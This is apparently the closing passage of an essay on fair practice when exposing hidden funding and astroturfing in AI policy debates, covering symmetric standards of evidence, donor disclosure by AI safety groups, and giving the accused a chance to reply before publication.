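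Readers can apply the test to their own side by imagining the same evidence used against a friend. If reposts by Chinese state media don't make the protesters in Utah Chinese agents, then similar wording doesn't prove that Nvidia paid a commentator. AI safety groups that want their opponents to name their donors should name their own. They may lose donors who value privacy, while their opponents still don't name theirs. Individuals who follow this rule can also lose allies, as Siegel did.

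Finally, investigators should let the accused reply before publication, and print the reply. Alethea's reply to Richards settled what its analysis could show, and Leading the Future confirmed in a statement that one of its contractors had used the fake news site. But a request for comment warns the accused, who may delete posts, threaten to sue or publish their own version first. Investigators should therefore save copies of everything before they ask, and set a short deadline.
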